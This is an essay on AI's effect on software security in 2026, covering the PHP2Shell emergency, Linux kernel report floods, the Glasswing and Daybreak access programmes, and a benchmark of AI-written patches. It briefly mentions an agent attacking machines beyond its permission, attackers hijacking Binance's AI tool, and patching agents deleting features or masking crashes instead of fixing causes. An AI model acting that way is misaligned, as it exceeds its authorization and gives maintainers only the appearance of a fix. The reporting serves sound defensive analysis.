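A model that can find flaws for a program's maintainers can also find them for criminals. In *AI's Hacking Skills Are Approaching an "Inflection Point"*, RunSybil's founders warned that attackers might have the advantage in the near term. Song thought that defenders could have it in the long run, because programmers would use AI to write safer code from the start. Both forecasts could be right, in which case much depends on how long attackers keep their advantage and how much damage they do in that time.

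By early December 2026, defenders had used AI to find a far larger number of serious flaws than attackers were known to have exploited. But they were finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them, and reporting a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix is installed on the affected machines.

### Why finding flaws is not enough

An attacker needs one flaw that works against one target, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, publish it, and persuade everyone who runs the software to install it. AI has made flaws much easier to find. It also helps with writing fixes, although Zhang and colleagues found that many patches by simple AI agents were wrong. It helps less with getting fixes installed, because that depends on the owners of millions of separate machines. Sandle (2026), in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity's new AI paradox*, argues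 that dealing with a flaw after someone finds it is increasingly the harder problem.

Fixing only some of a program's flaws helps defenders little, because an attacker needs to find only one. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker's search has a 5 per cent chance of finding each one. The attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the maintainers fix half of the flaws, that chance falls only to 92 per cent. If they fix 90, it is still 40 per cent.

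That calculation assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, which is too pessimistic if they use similar models. If maintainers search first and fix everything that a model reliably finds, an attacker with the same model is left with only the flaws it finds less reliably. Maintainers can also search new code before its release, when a flaw can't yet hurt anyone, and one fix protects every user who installs it. Song's forecast requires programmers to add new flaws more slowly than maintainers remove old ones. Safer code written with AI would help, but a large amount of hastily written code would not.

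But until a fix is ready, the same overlap hurts defenders. If two friendly teams can find a flaw independently, a hostile team may find it too, so maintainers can't count on keeping it secret for long.

Publishing the fix also puts machines that haven't installed it in more danger, because anyone can compare the program before and after the change and see which lines the developers altered. CyberGym's highest level imitates this situation. Attackers have worked this way for years, but the comparison took skill and time, and agents reduce the need for both.

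### The load on maintainers

The Linux kernel offers some of the clearest figures on how much work the new searches create. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) describes a graph by the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman that shows how many vulnerabilities with CVE numbers each release fixed. The count was around 500 per release between versions 6.9 and 6.19, rose to about 1,000 with Linux 7.0, and passed 1,500 with Linux 7.2. The figure of nearly 2,000 in some headlines was a forecast for Linux 7.3.

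These are flaws that developers fixed, not flaws that they added. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* attributes the rise mainly to people searching the code with AI tools rather than to a decline in the kernel's security. According to TechSpot, the vast majority of the flaws are low priority or affect drivers and features that developers abandoned long ago.

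The rising count puts anyone still running last year's kernel at greater risk, because that kernel has the same flaws as before and attackers now have a public list of them, while users who install each new release have 1,500 fewer flaws to worry about.

The count understates the problem for maintainers, who also have to read the reports and patches that lead nowhere. TechSpot reports that kernel maintainers received two or three security reports a week two years ago and now receive five to ten a day, at least an elevenfold rise. In May 2026, Torvalds called the kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, wrote, "We are completely overwhelmed." He estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one batch were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications driven by AI.

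Maintainers have also reduced the work by deleting code. Earlier in 2026 they removed a batch of old drivers and the kernel's whole system for ISDN, a digital telephone standard from the 1980s. The deleted code contained dozens of vulnerabilities with CVE numbers. Deleting code is one of the few defensive measures that get rid of flaws nobody has found yet.

In November, Torvalds suggested that the flood of AI reports might be settling. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*, his reason was that one part of the kernel, the Berkeley Packet Filter, had received more AI-written fixes than AI bug reports. A report that comes with a good fix saves maintainers time. But this was only one part of the kernel, and Kicinski had complained about patches. Somebody must review each patch, so a shift from reports to fixes may just replace one kind of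 work with another. OpenAI also still had many reports to send from its October kernel search, whose results it had published less than a week before Torvalds's comment.

Most open-source projects have far fewer developers than the Linux kernel. PHP, the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites, relies on a small group of volunteers and contractors to handle security reports. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a team member must read each report and try to reproduce the problem before anyone gives a verdict. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, about seven for every vulnerability published. During the same months, the team was also working in secret on the most serious flaws of the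 year.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released emergency fixes for two flaws known as PHP2Shell. Under the right conditions, either flaw could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) rates each flaw 9.2 out of 10 for severity.

Headlines credited AI with discovering the PHP flaws. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, reported that OpenAI called them "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said that frontier AI had found them before attackers did. PHP's maintainers give people more of the credit. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the more dangerous flaw in 2024 while fixing a problem from an outside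 audit. The security team suspected it might be exploitable but could not find a way to exploit it.

The team then failed to agree on a fix. The flaw was in code that nearly every request to a PHP website uses. Each proposed fix would have broken existing software, created new ways to crash a server, or required changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team made decisions by consensus, had few people who knew this code deeply, and had no proof that the problem was urgent. Work stopped and restarted over many months, a delay the PHP Foundation calls "a structural failure".

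AI-assisted research ended the deadlock. On 30 July 2026, the security company Calif began auditing PHP as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a way to run code on a server through the old flaw, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem. The security company Wiz reported another line of attack on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September. From 11 August, the fix was the top priority for everyone working on security at the Foundation, and some eventually worked through weekends and around the clock.

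The AI-assisted teams rediscovered a problem that a person had already suspected, and their most important contribution was proof that it was dangerous. That still helps defenders a lot, because maintainers with too many reports tend to put off dealing with a theoretical danger, and a working exploit proves the danger is real. The case also shows that the models' reliability varies. The Foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, apparently before the August reports, and either the scan missed the flaw or nobody realised from its output how serious it was.

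The public fix came 71 days after Calif's report. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, says the maintainers used part of this time to get fixes to the biggest web-hosting companies in advance. The plan worked until the afternoon of 20 October, two days before the planned release, when the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online. The project published its fixes the next day. The leak therefore seems to have given defenders about one day less to prepare, and a CVE number alone reveals little about how a flaw works.

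*PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that website operators around the world, including government agencies and media organisations, deliberately took services offline on 21 October. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Popular AI points out that this downtime is not evidence that anyone had hacked the sites.

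### What attackers did with the PHP flaws

Amazon detected the first known attack attempt on 17 October, before the leak, according to Poireault (2026) in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. Whittaker thinks some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Both explanations are plausible, because by then the maintainers had shared the details with hosting companies and several research teams, and at least two of those teams had found the main flaw independently.

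Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass activity began soon after the fixes came out, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Most of this activity consisted of attempted break-ins. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that, as of the afternoon of 26 October, there was no widespread exploitation and no publicly known case of a successful attack on a real organisation.

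The clearest successes at that point were against honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract and record attacks. Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 times when attackers became able to run commands on his decoys. He had configured them to make the attack easier, so his results show that the attack could work, though it might not work on an ordinary server.

Reports of real break-ins followed within days.

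| Source of the evidence | What it recorded | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Delft Threat Intelligence Lab, by 26 October | More than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses in 70 countries | Many people were trying |
| Karimi's decoys, by 26 October | 35 successful attacks on deliberately favourable servers | The attack could work |
| GreyNoise, by 29 October | At least six successful exploitations | Some attackers were succeeding |
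| Dream, by 29 October | 25 servers under an attacker's full control | A skilled attacker could use a flaw against chosen targets |

Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, said on 23 October that an attack on a European government agency was related to the PHP flaws. It withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm that the attackers had used the flaws to get in.

The most serious allegation comes from the security company Dream, which attributes the attack it investigated to a Chinese attacker. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the affected servers included some affiliated with the US government. The attacker used PHP2Shell to run commands on a firewall product, then exploited a second flaw, in Linux, because the first didn't give full control. Dream recovered a version of the exploit that the attacker had adapted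 to that firewall. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes the exploit as AI-assisted. The account comes from Dream's own investigation, and the company sells protection against such attacks, but recovered attack tools are better evidence than a guess from network traffic.

If Dream is right, this attacker worked carefully against one product, whereas people had feared a single exploit that would work against millions of websites at once. AI may matter most for attacks of this kind, because tailoring an exploit to each target used to take too much expert time to be worth doing often.

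The absence of mass attacks is some evidence that AI does not turn every published fix into a disaster within hours. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said on about 26 October that the whole industry had spent nearly a week using its AI budgets on the flaws. His answer to whether attackers were exploiting them reliably and indiscriminately was still "a firm 'No.'" Part of the reason is that the flaws were, according to Whittaker, not easy to exploit, and he concludes that "we got lucky".

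Defenders may not be able to rely on that difficulty for long. Trail of Bits built an exploit that works against servers with normal settings, and its chief executive, Dan Guido, described it as "production-grade". The company has not released it. A hostile team of similar skill might have built one too and used it secretly.

*PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the project fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, one of which existed because an October fix had been incomplete. Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another flaw that reopened the same line of attack. Server owners who had rushed to update in October had to do it again. Repeated emergencies make defence harder, because each one uses up some of the goodwill and spare time that the next will need.

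In early December, Irei asked whether the month that some called "Black October" had been a real emergency or an overreaction. Low damage alone can't settle the question, because early fixes and precautionary shutdowns may have prevented more. The severity of the flaws, the Trail of Bits exploit and the break-ins that Dream described all support treating the flaws as an emergency. It is harder to judge whether taking whole websites offline was worthwhile, because nobody knows how many of those sites attackers would have broken into that week.

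The episode is mild evidence that defenders gain first. Calif and OpenAI proved the danger 67 days before the earliest known attack attempt, and the largest hosts received fixes before the public did. Without the August reports, the fix might still have been stalled when an attacker worked out how to use the flaw. But the outcome depended on a few exhausted people finishing a difficult repair in time, and Whittaker says the number of contributors has barely grown while bug reports have increased. The Foundation did add two people to its security work in July and September, and the security team is moving to majority decisions.

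### Whether criminals use flaws that AI discovered

RunSybil's founders would have a much stronger case if criminals were regularly using zero-days that the criminals' own AI had found. The attempt that Amazon detected on 17 October may be an example, since the fixes were not yet public. But the attacker could have learned of the flaws from someone who already knew about them, or found them without AI. Dream's case involved using AI to build an exploit, which is different from finding the flaw.

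It is hard to prove that a criminal used AI to find a vulnerability. An attack looks the same to its victim whether a person or a model found the flaw. Investigators would need the attacker's records, which rarely survive. Public reports therefore probably undercount such cases, though nobody can say by how much.

Earlier evidence of criminal use mostly concerns speed and scale. The October 2025 essay on Schneier on Security cites a report by the security company Check Point that hackers used a tool called HexStrike-AI to create agents that scan networks, exploit weaknesses and keep their access afterwards. In the short run, attackers may gain more from exploiting published flaws faster than from getting better at finding new ones, and every flaw that defenders find and fix adds to the number of published flaws.

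News reports can easily blur these distinctions. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that, according to Binance's own investigation, the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. Readers might naturally count the theft as damage from AI hacking.

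But the AI tool belonged to Binance. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element and that the attackers could have done everything else without AI. On his account, the theft shows the danger of giving an AI tool access that an intruder can take over. The theft cost far more than any known attack using the PHP flaws, but it doesn't show how well models find flaws in software.

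### How much time defenders have

The most capable models for finding flaws are closed, so customers use them through the developer's systems. The developer can limit who has access, refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse. These controls are imperfect, and criminals have already used Claude. But users can remove any controls built into an open-weight model, and nobody can take the model back once someone has downloaded it.

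In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. That gap roughly measures the head start defenders get by using a new closed model before criminals can run a similar one without supervision. Early access for selected defenders can lengthen that head start a little.

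On that estimate, an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would appear in October or November. One comparable to GPT-6 Cyber, which found the 948 kernel flaws, would appear in about May or June 2027. Only 61 of those flaws had fixes in the kernel when OpenAI's run and its analysis ended. Developers would have about half a year to fix the rest, and users would have to install the fixes in that time.

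The PHP case suggests that a six-month head start is tight. The main PHP fix took 71 days even when it was everyone's top priority, which would leave server owners less than four months to install it. Most flaws get less attention from maintainers, though most are also easier to fix.

The head start could be shorter in practice. An attacker needs only a model good enough to find a flaw the defenders have missed, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 is already useful for that. TechSpot credits it with helping to uncover more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects. That figure may be inflated, because Echo found that GLM-5.3 was the worst of three models at judging what an attacker could exploit. Still, anyone with enough computing power can already find the flaws that current open-weight models are able to detect, so defenders no longer have a head start on those flaws.

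Open-weight models also help defenders. A small project that no AI company has chosen for early access can run one on its own code, and the model's developer can't withdraw it or raise the price. The benefit depends on whether the project has people to check the results and fix the real vulnerabilities.

A head start for defenders does not protect machines that never receive updates, and Arghire reported that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. The owners of those servers are worse off once a fix is public. For them, the near-term danger that RunSybil's founders warned about lasts until somebody updates or replaces the server.

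## What became of the remedies the article proposed

In Knight's article, Song proposed giving security researchers early access to new models and using AI to write safer code from the start.

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were both running large early-access programmes, which had led to fixes for many serious flaws. Most of the documented fixes were in software whose owners could repair it themselves. Volunteer projects had fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The goal of making software safer from the start was still mostly unmet. AI was catching some new mistakes within days, but there was little public evidence that programs written with AI contained fewer flaws. The best AI agents got only about 60 per cent of difficult repairs right.

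### Project Glasswing

Anthropic went further than Song had suggested by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven outside launch partners, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon's cloud business, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and security companies such as Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access.

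Anthropic promised these organisations up to $100 million in credits to use the model. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups to help maintainers cope with the vulnerabilities the model found. The great majority of the funding was therefore for finding vulnerabilities from the start.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

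Anthropic published the first results on 22 May in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities in their software. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a short summary of a Reuters story, reports a total of over 100,000 vulnerabilities by July but does not break them down by severity.

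Outsiders can't check most of these figures, because Anthropic is withholding the details until fixes are widely installed. The steep rise in serious vulnerabilities that partner companies have published is the best outside sign that many fixes followed. Anthropic also says that customers of Claude Security, its scanning product, used a public model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code in three weeks.

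### Few fixes in open-source software

Anthropic itself also used Mythos to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, outside firms and Anthropic's staff had checked 1,752 of the findings that the model rated high or critical. About 91 per cent were real flaws, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had said.

Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only cover flaws already patched, which leaves out the other roughly 455. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, counted 97 patches for 1,596 reports of flaws of every severity, sent to 281 projects.

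Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes. Most reports were still within the usual 90-day period before publication, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers had more work than they could handle. If the first reason had been the main one, the number of fixes should have risen sharply over the summer.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks the public list that Anthropic keeps of its open-source findings. The number of flaws Anthropic had marked as fixed rose slowly, from 202 on 8 September to 217 on 2 November, while its total number of findings grew from 26,153 to 37,966. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis for the security company, called the result "a staggering failure".

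The fix rate of 0.6 per cent (217 fixes for 37,966 findings) is too harsh on the maintainers, because nobody had yet told them about most of the flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a breakdown that allows a fairer comparison. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn findings, about 5,080 had reached maintainers, who had fixed 4 per cent of them. Many of those reports were recent, but even if all 217 fixes were for the roughly 2,500 valid findings on Anthropic's September list, maintainers had fixed only about one in eleven of those.

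The list probably misses some fixes. VulnCheck itself attributed 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed, and developers usually publish a CVE only when a fix is ready. Some of the roughly 1,650 duplicates may be flaws that someone else found and repaired first. Garrity counted the duplicates against the project, but a fix protects users equally well no matter who reported the flaw.

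He also pointed out that attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws, which he took as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful programme would also keep that number low by fixing flaws before anyone used them, so the figure doesn't show whether the flaws were harmless or maintainers repaired dangerous ones in time.

The need for human checking has also limited the programme. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The new service, OSS Scanner, lets maintainers ask for reports that nobody has checked.

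Early tests of its accuracy gave very different results. In *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that penetration testers examined 97 serious findings from 48 projects and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but already known, and one invalid. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said the reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. At curl, however, maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports and confirmed six as low severity, with nine still to assess.

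Both results are plausible. The testers looked only at findings the model rated as serious, while curl had already been through several AI searches and documents many of the limitations that a model may wrongly report as flaws. A project in curl's position will get a higher proportion of false alarms because fewer real flaws remain.

### Daybreak and its restricted models

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, also reserves its most useful tools, the "Cyber" versions of its models, for approved defenders. *OpenAI Expands Daybreak to Help Defenders Patch Flaws* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the full release of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June. OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber and two levels of access, Blue and Red, in August, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

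These versions refuse far less than the standard ones. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 per cent of the advanced security requests in an internal test, while the standard GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent. The test mainly measured how often the models refused, since the standard model was built to refuse such work. But it does show how much help is unavailable to researchers without approval.

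OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced the newest of these models on 5 November. OpenAI trained it to stay within the limits researchers set, which matters because an agent might otherwise test a machine it has no permission to attack. OpenAI is now offering defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits, ten times what Anthropic promised in April. Credits help organisations that have staff to use them, but a volunteer with no spare time gains little from another search for vulnerabilities.

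### Patch the Planet

In June, OpenAI and Trail of Bits began a programme that dealt with the shortage of people. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* describes a first week in which the company cleared the schedules of dozens of engineers and gave them GPT-5.5-Cyber to work on 19 open-source projects, including curl, Python and Go.

Engineers checked every security report by hand before a maintainer saw it. They reproduced the problem, compared it with the project's documentation, removed duplicates and corrected the severity. They also wrote and tested patches in the form each project preferred. OpenAI says the manual review was necessary because its models, though very good at finding flaws, still produce many false positives.

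The engineers publicly submitted 64 pull requests (proposed code changes), and maintainers had accepted 37 by the time Trail of Bits published its account. The engineers also filed 51 issues (public reports of a problem), and maintainers had closed 19 of them with a fix.

These counts include many changes that added tests, automatic scanning or features that maintainers had wanted for some time, so they aren't counts of vulnerabilities. Trail of Bits says that its best contributions were arguably not security fixes. The public count also leaves out flaws that the engineers reported privately, as many projects require for anything serious. In one such case, the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and accepted eight fixes within hours.

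The tools may prove more useful than the first week's fixes. GPT-5.5-Cyber set up a complete fuzzing system for a heavily reviewed C library in less than a day, a job that Trail of Bits thinks would take one of its experts two to three weeks. The engineers also found that models rate nearly everything as critical unless someone tells them how a project defines severity. Written guidance from pyca, a Python cryptography project, greatly reduced false positives.

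The acceptance rate looks far better than Glasswing's, though the two programmes sent maintainers different things. The more basic difference is that Trail of Bits works on a smaller scale. At 19 projects a week, it would need about a year to cover as many projects as Anthropic had searched by May, with only one week for each. Over 30 projects had joined by late June, and others were waiting.

The programme's most important known result came later, when Calif audited PHP and proved that an old flaw was dangerous. This is the clearest public case in which early access led to the repair of a flaw that attackers then tried to use.

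### Who gets access, and for how long

The first Glasswing partners were mostly very large companies, some of which sell security products. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It also notes that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI make money from models they consider too dangerous to release freely. Whatever the reasons for selecting partners, a security firm that gets the best model gains an advantage over one that doesn't.

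Smaller projects are easily left out. Stenberg accepted access to Mythos for curl but never received it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service is for established projects that already keep up with reports of serious flaws, and that brand-new ones don't usually qualify. This is sensible, since more reports would overwhelm a project that is already behind, but the projects with the fewest people therefore get the least help from the service.

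Anthropic replies that its first partners maintain software that billions of people use, so a fix at Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects many people who never use the model. It agrees that access must become much wider, and says hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) offered a compromise in which customers can have the model scan code they own and receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't give it instructions directly. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security.

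That makes it harder to misuse the model, but a researcher who wants to follow an unusual idea still needs direct access. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into a three-level verification programme that any security team can apply to join. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* confirms that the company's newest Mythos model is still available only to organisations it has vetted. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run such work, but Anthropic still decides who gets access.

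In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. Anthropic has good reason to withhold unfixed flaws, because publishing them would help attackers, but it could still let an independent auditor see the full list and publish how many flaws in partners' software were real, serious and fixed.

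The US government has also become involved in access decisions. On 2 June, hours after Anthropic announced its expansion, the Trump administration signed an executive order on AI security that CyberScoop called "scaled-back". Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) says the order disclaims any licensing requirement and calls for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and the analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

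The order differs somewhat from Song's proposal because it gives access to the government and not to independent researchers. Thirty days may be enough to test what a model can do, but it's too short for many repairs, such as the main PHP fix, which took 71 days. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so the public can't tell whether it has led to any fixes.

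The length of the head start depends on what counts as its end. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos-class models, on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began. Fable 5 passes some high-risk security requests to a weaker model, so attackers didn't get all the capabilities that partners had. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, possibly without safeguards. Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models falls at the short end of that range.

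On either estimate, much of the head start had passed by November, when maintainers had fixed about 4 per cent of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Extending the head start would help only if more people were available to fix flaws, which is the strongest argument for programmes like Patch the Planet.

### Safer code from the start

Song's second remedy, using AI to write more secure code, would leave fewer flaws to find. Knight reported that her lab had shown AI could generate more secure code than most programmers write, but he gave no measurements. In a convincing test, people and models would write the same programs, and researchers would search both versions equally hard and compare the number of serious flaws. The figures that Song's group published with CyberGym-E2E measure how well AI finds and repairs flaws in existing programs, not how securely it writes new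 code.

The best evidence so far is for catching mistakes soon after programmers make them. OpenAI reported five exploitable flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and developers fixed three of them within days of the flaws entering the code. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners use Mythos to check code before release, but gives no figures. Checks like these keep flaws from reaching users even if programmers make as many mistakes as before.

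Writing software in a memory-safe language such as Rust or Java normally prevents the memory errors that C and C++ allow. These languages either reject the code before it runs or stop the program when it would misuse memory. The benefit could be very large, because most of the high-severity flaws in the reports that *CyberGym* cites are memory errors.

But memory-safe languages do not prevent every memory flaw. Programs that control hardware need direct access to memory, so Rust lets programmers mark sections of code as "unsafe", which turns off part of the protection. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found a memory flaw in an unsafe section of a program written in a memory-safe language. The program separates cloud customers who share a machine. Mythos could not turn the flaw into a working exploit. Languages such as PHP and Ruby protect programmers from memory errors in their own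 code, but the software that runs those languages is largely written in C.

A memory-safe language also doesn't prevent mistakes in a program's logic. A server written entirely in Rust can still send one customer's records to another, as in the case Sybil reported. AI could make it much cheaper to rewrite old C programs, and Anthropic lists this among the uses of its models. But a rewrite that removes memory errors can introduce new logic errors.

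Machine-checked proofs can rule out logic errors too, if someone states exactly what the program must do. A programmer or a model writes that statement in a precise mathematical language, along with a proof that the code always meets it, and a separate program checks every step. The proof covers every possible input, not just the many that fuzzing tests. The method suits AI because the checker rejects a wrong proof however convincing it looks, so a model can fail many times without harm.

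The difficult part is stating the right rule to prove, because a proof can rule out every violation of a rule without showing that the rule is the right one. For example, a proof might establish that a service shows records only to users whom the login system lists as their owners. If the login system lists the wrong owner, the data leaks even though the proof is correct. Proofs also rest on assumptions about the hardware and any unproven software underneath.

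### How reliable AI-written fixes are

AI-written repairs would help with both remedies by relieving maintainers and keeping flaws out of new releases. The most demanding test of such repairs is *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), which researchers at the University of Maryland released in September. It tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs from 32 projects. For each flaw, the agents received the code, an input that crashed the program and a report of which functions were running when it crashed.

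The researchers chose flaws whose real cause lay outside those functions, so an agent couldn't succeed just by adding a check where the crash happened. They also moved each old flaw into a newer version of its program and rewrote the surrounding code to prevent agents from repeating a fix they had seen in training. On an older benchmark, about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly the same as the original developers' fixes.

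Older tests often accept any patch that stops the original crash. Shen and colleagues also tried related inputs that reached the same flaw in other ways. They checked that the repaired program still produced the right output from harmless inputs and passed the project's own tests.

| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Stopped related crashes too | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
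| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, from the DARPA winner Team Atlanta | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

The agents failed most often by adding a narrow check near the crash without fixing the underlying mistake. Some stopped the crash by removing the affected feature. One deleted the code that a network-monitoring program used to read details of encrypted connections, which made the program safe but much less useful. All the agents failed on 67 of the 213 tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task lifted the best agent's score only from 59.2 to 61.5 per cent.

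The researchers read the Codex patches that had passed the stricter checks and found that about 7 per cent still left part of the cause unfixed. CyberGym-E2E's repair-only task had less strict checks, so its scores of 83 to 87 per cent probably include more patches of this kind.

PatchBench understates how well AI repairs the average flaw, because the researchers deliberately left out cases where the cause is close to the crash. Success rates also rise with better models, from 42.3 per cent for GPT-5 to 58.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol in the same scaffold, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. But on flaws this hard, when a patch from the best agent tested stops the crash, a maintainer should expect it to be right only about six times in ten.
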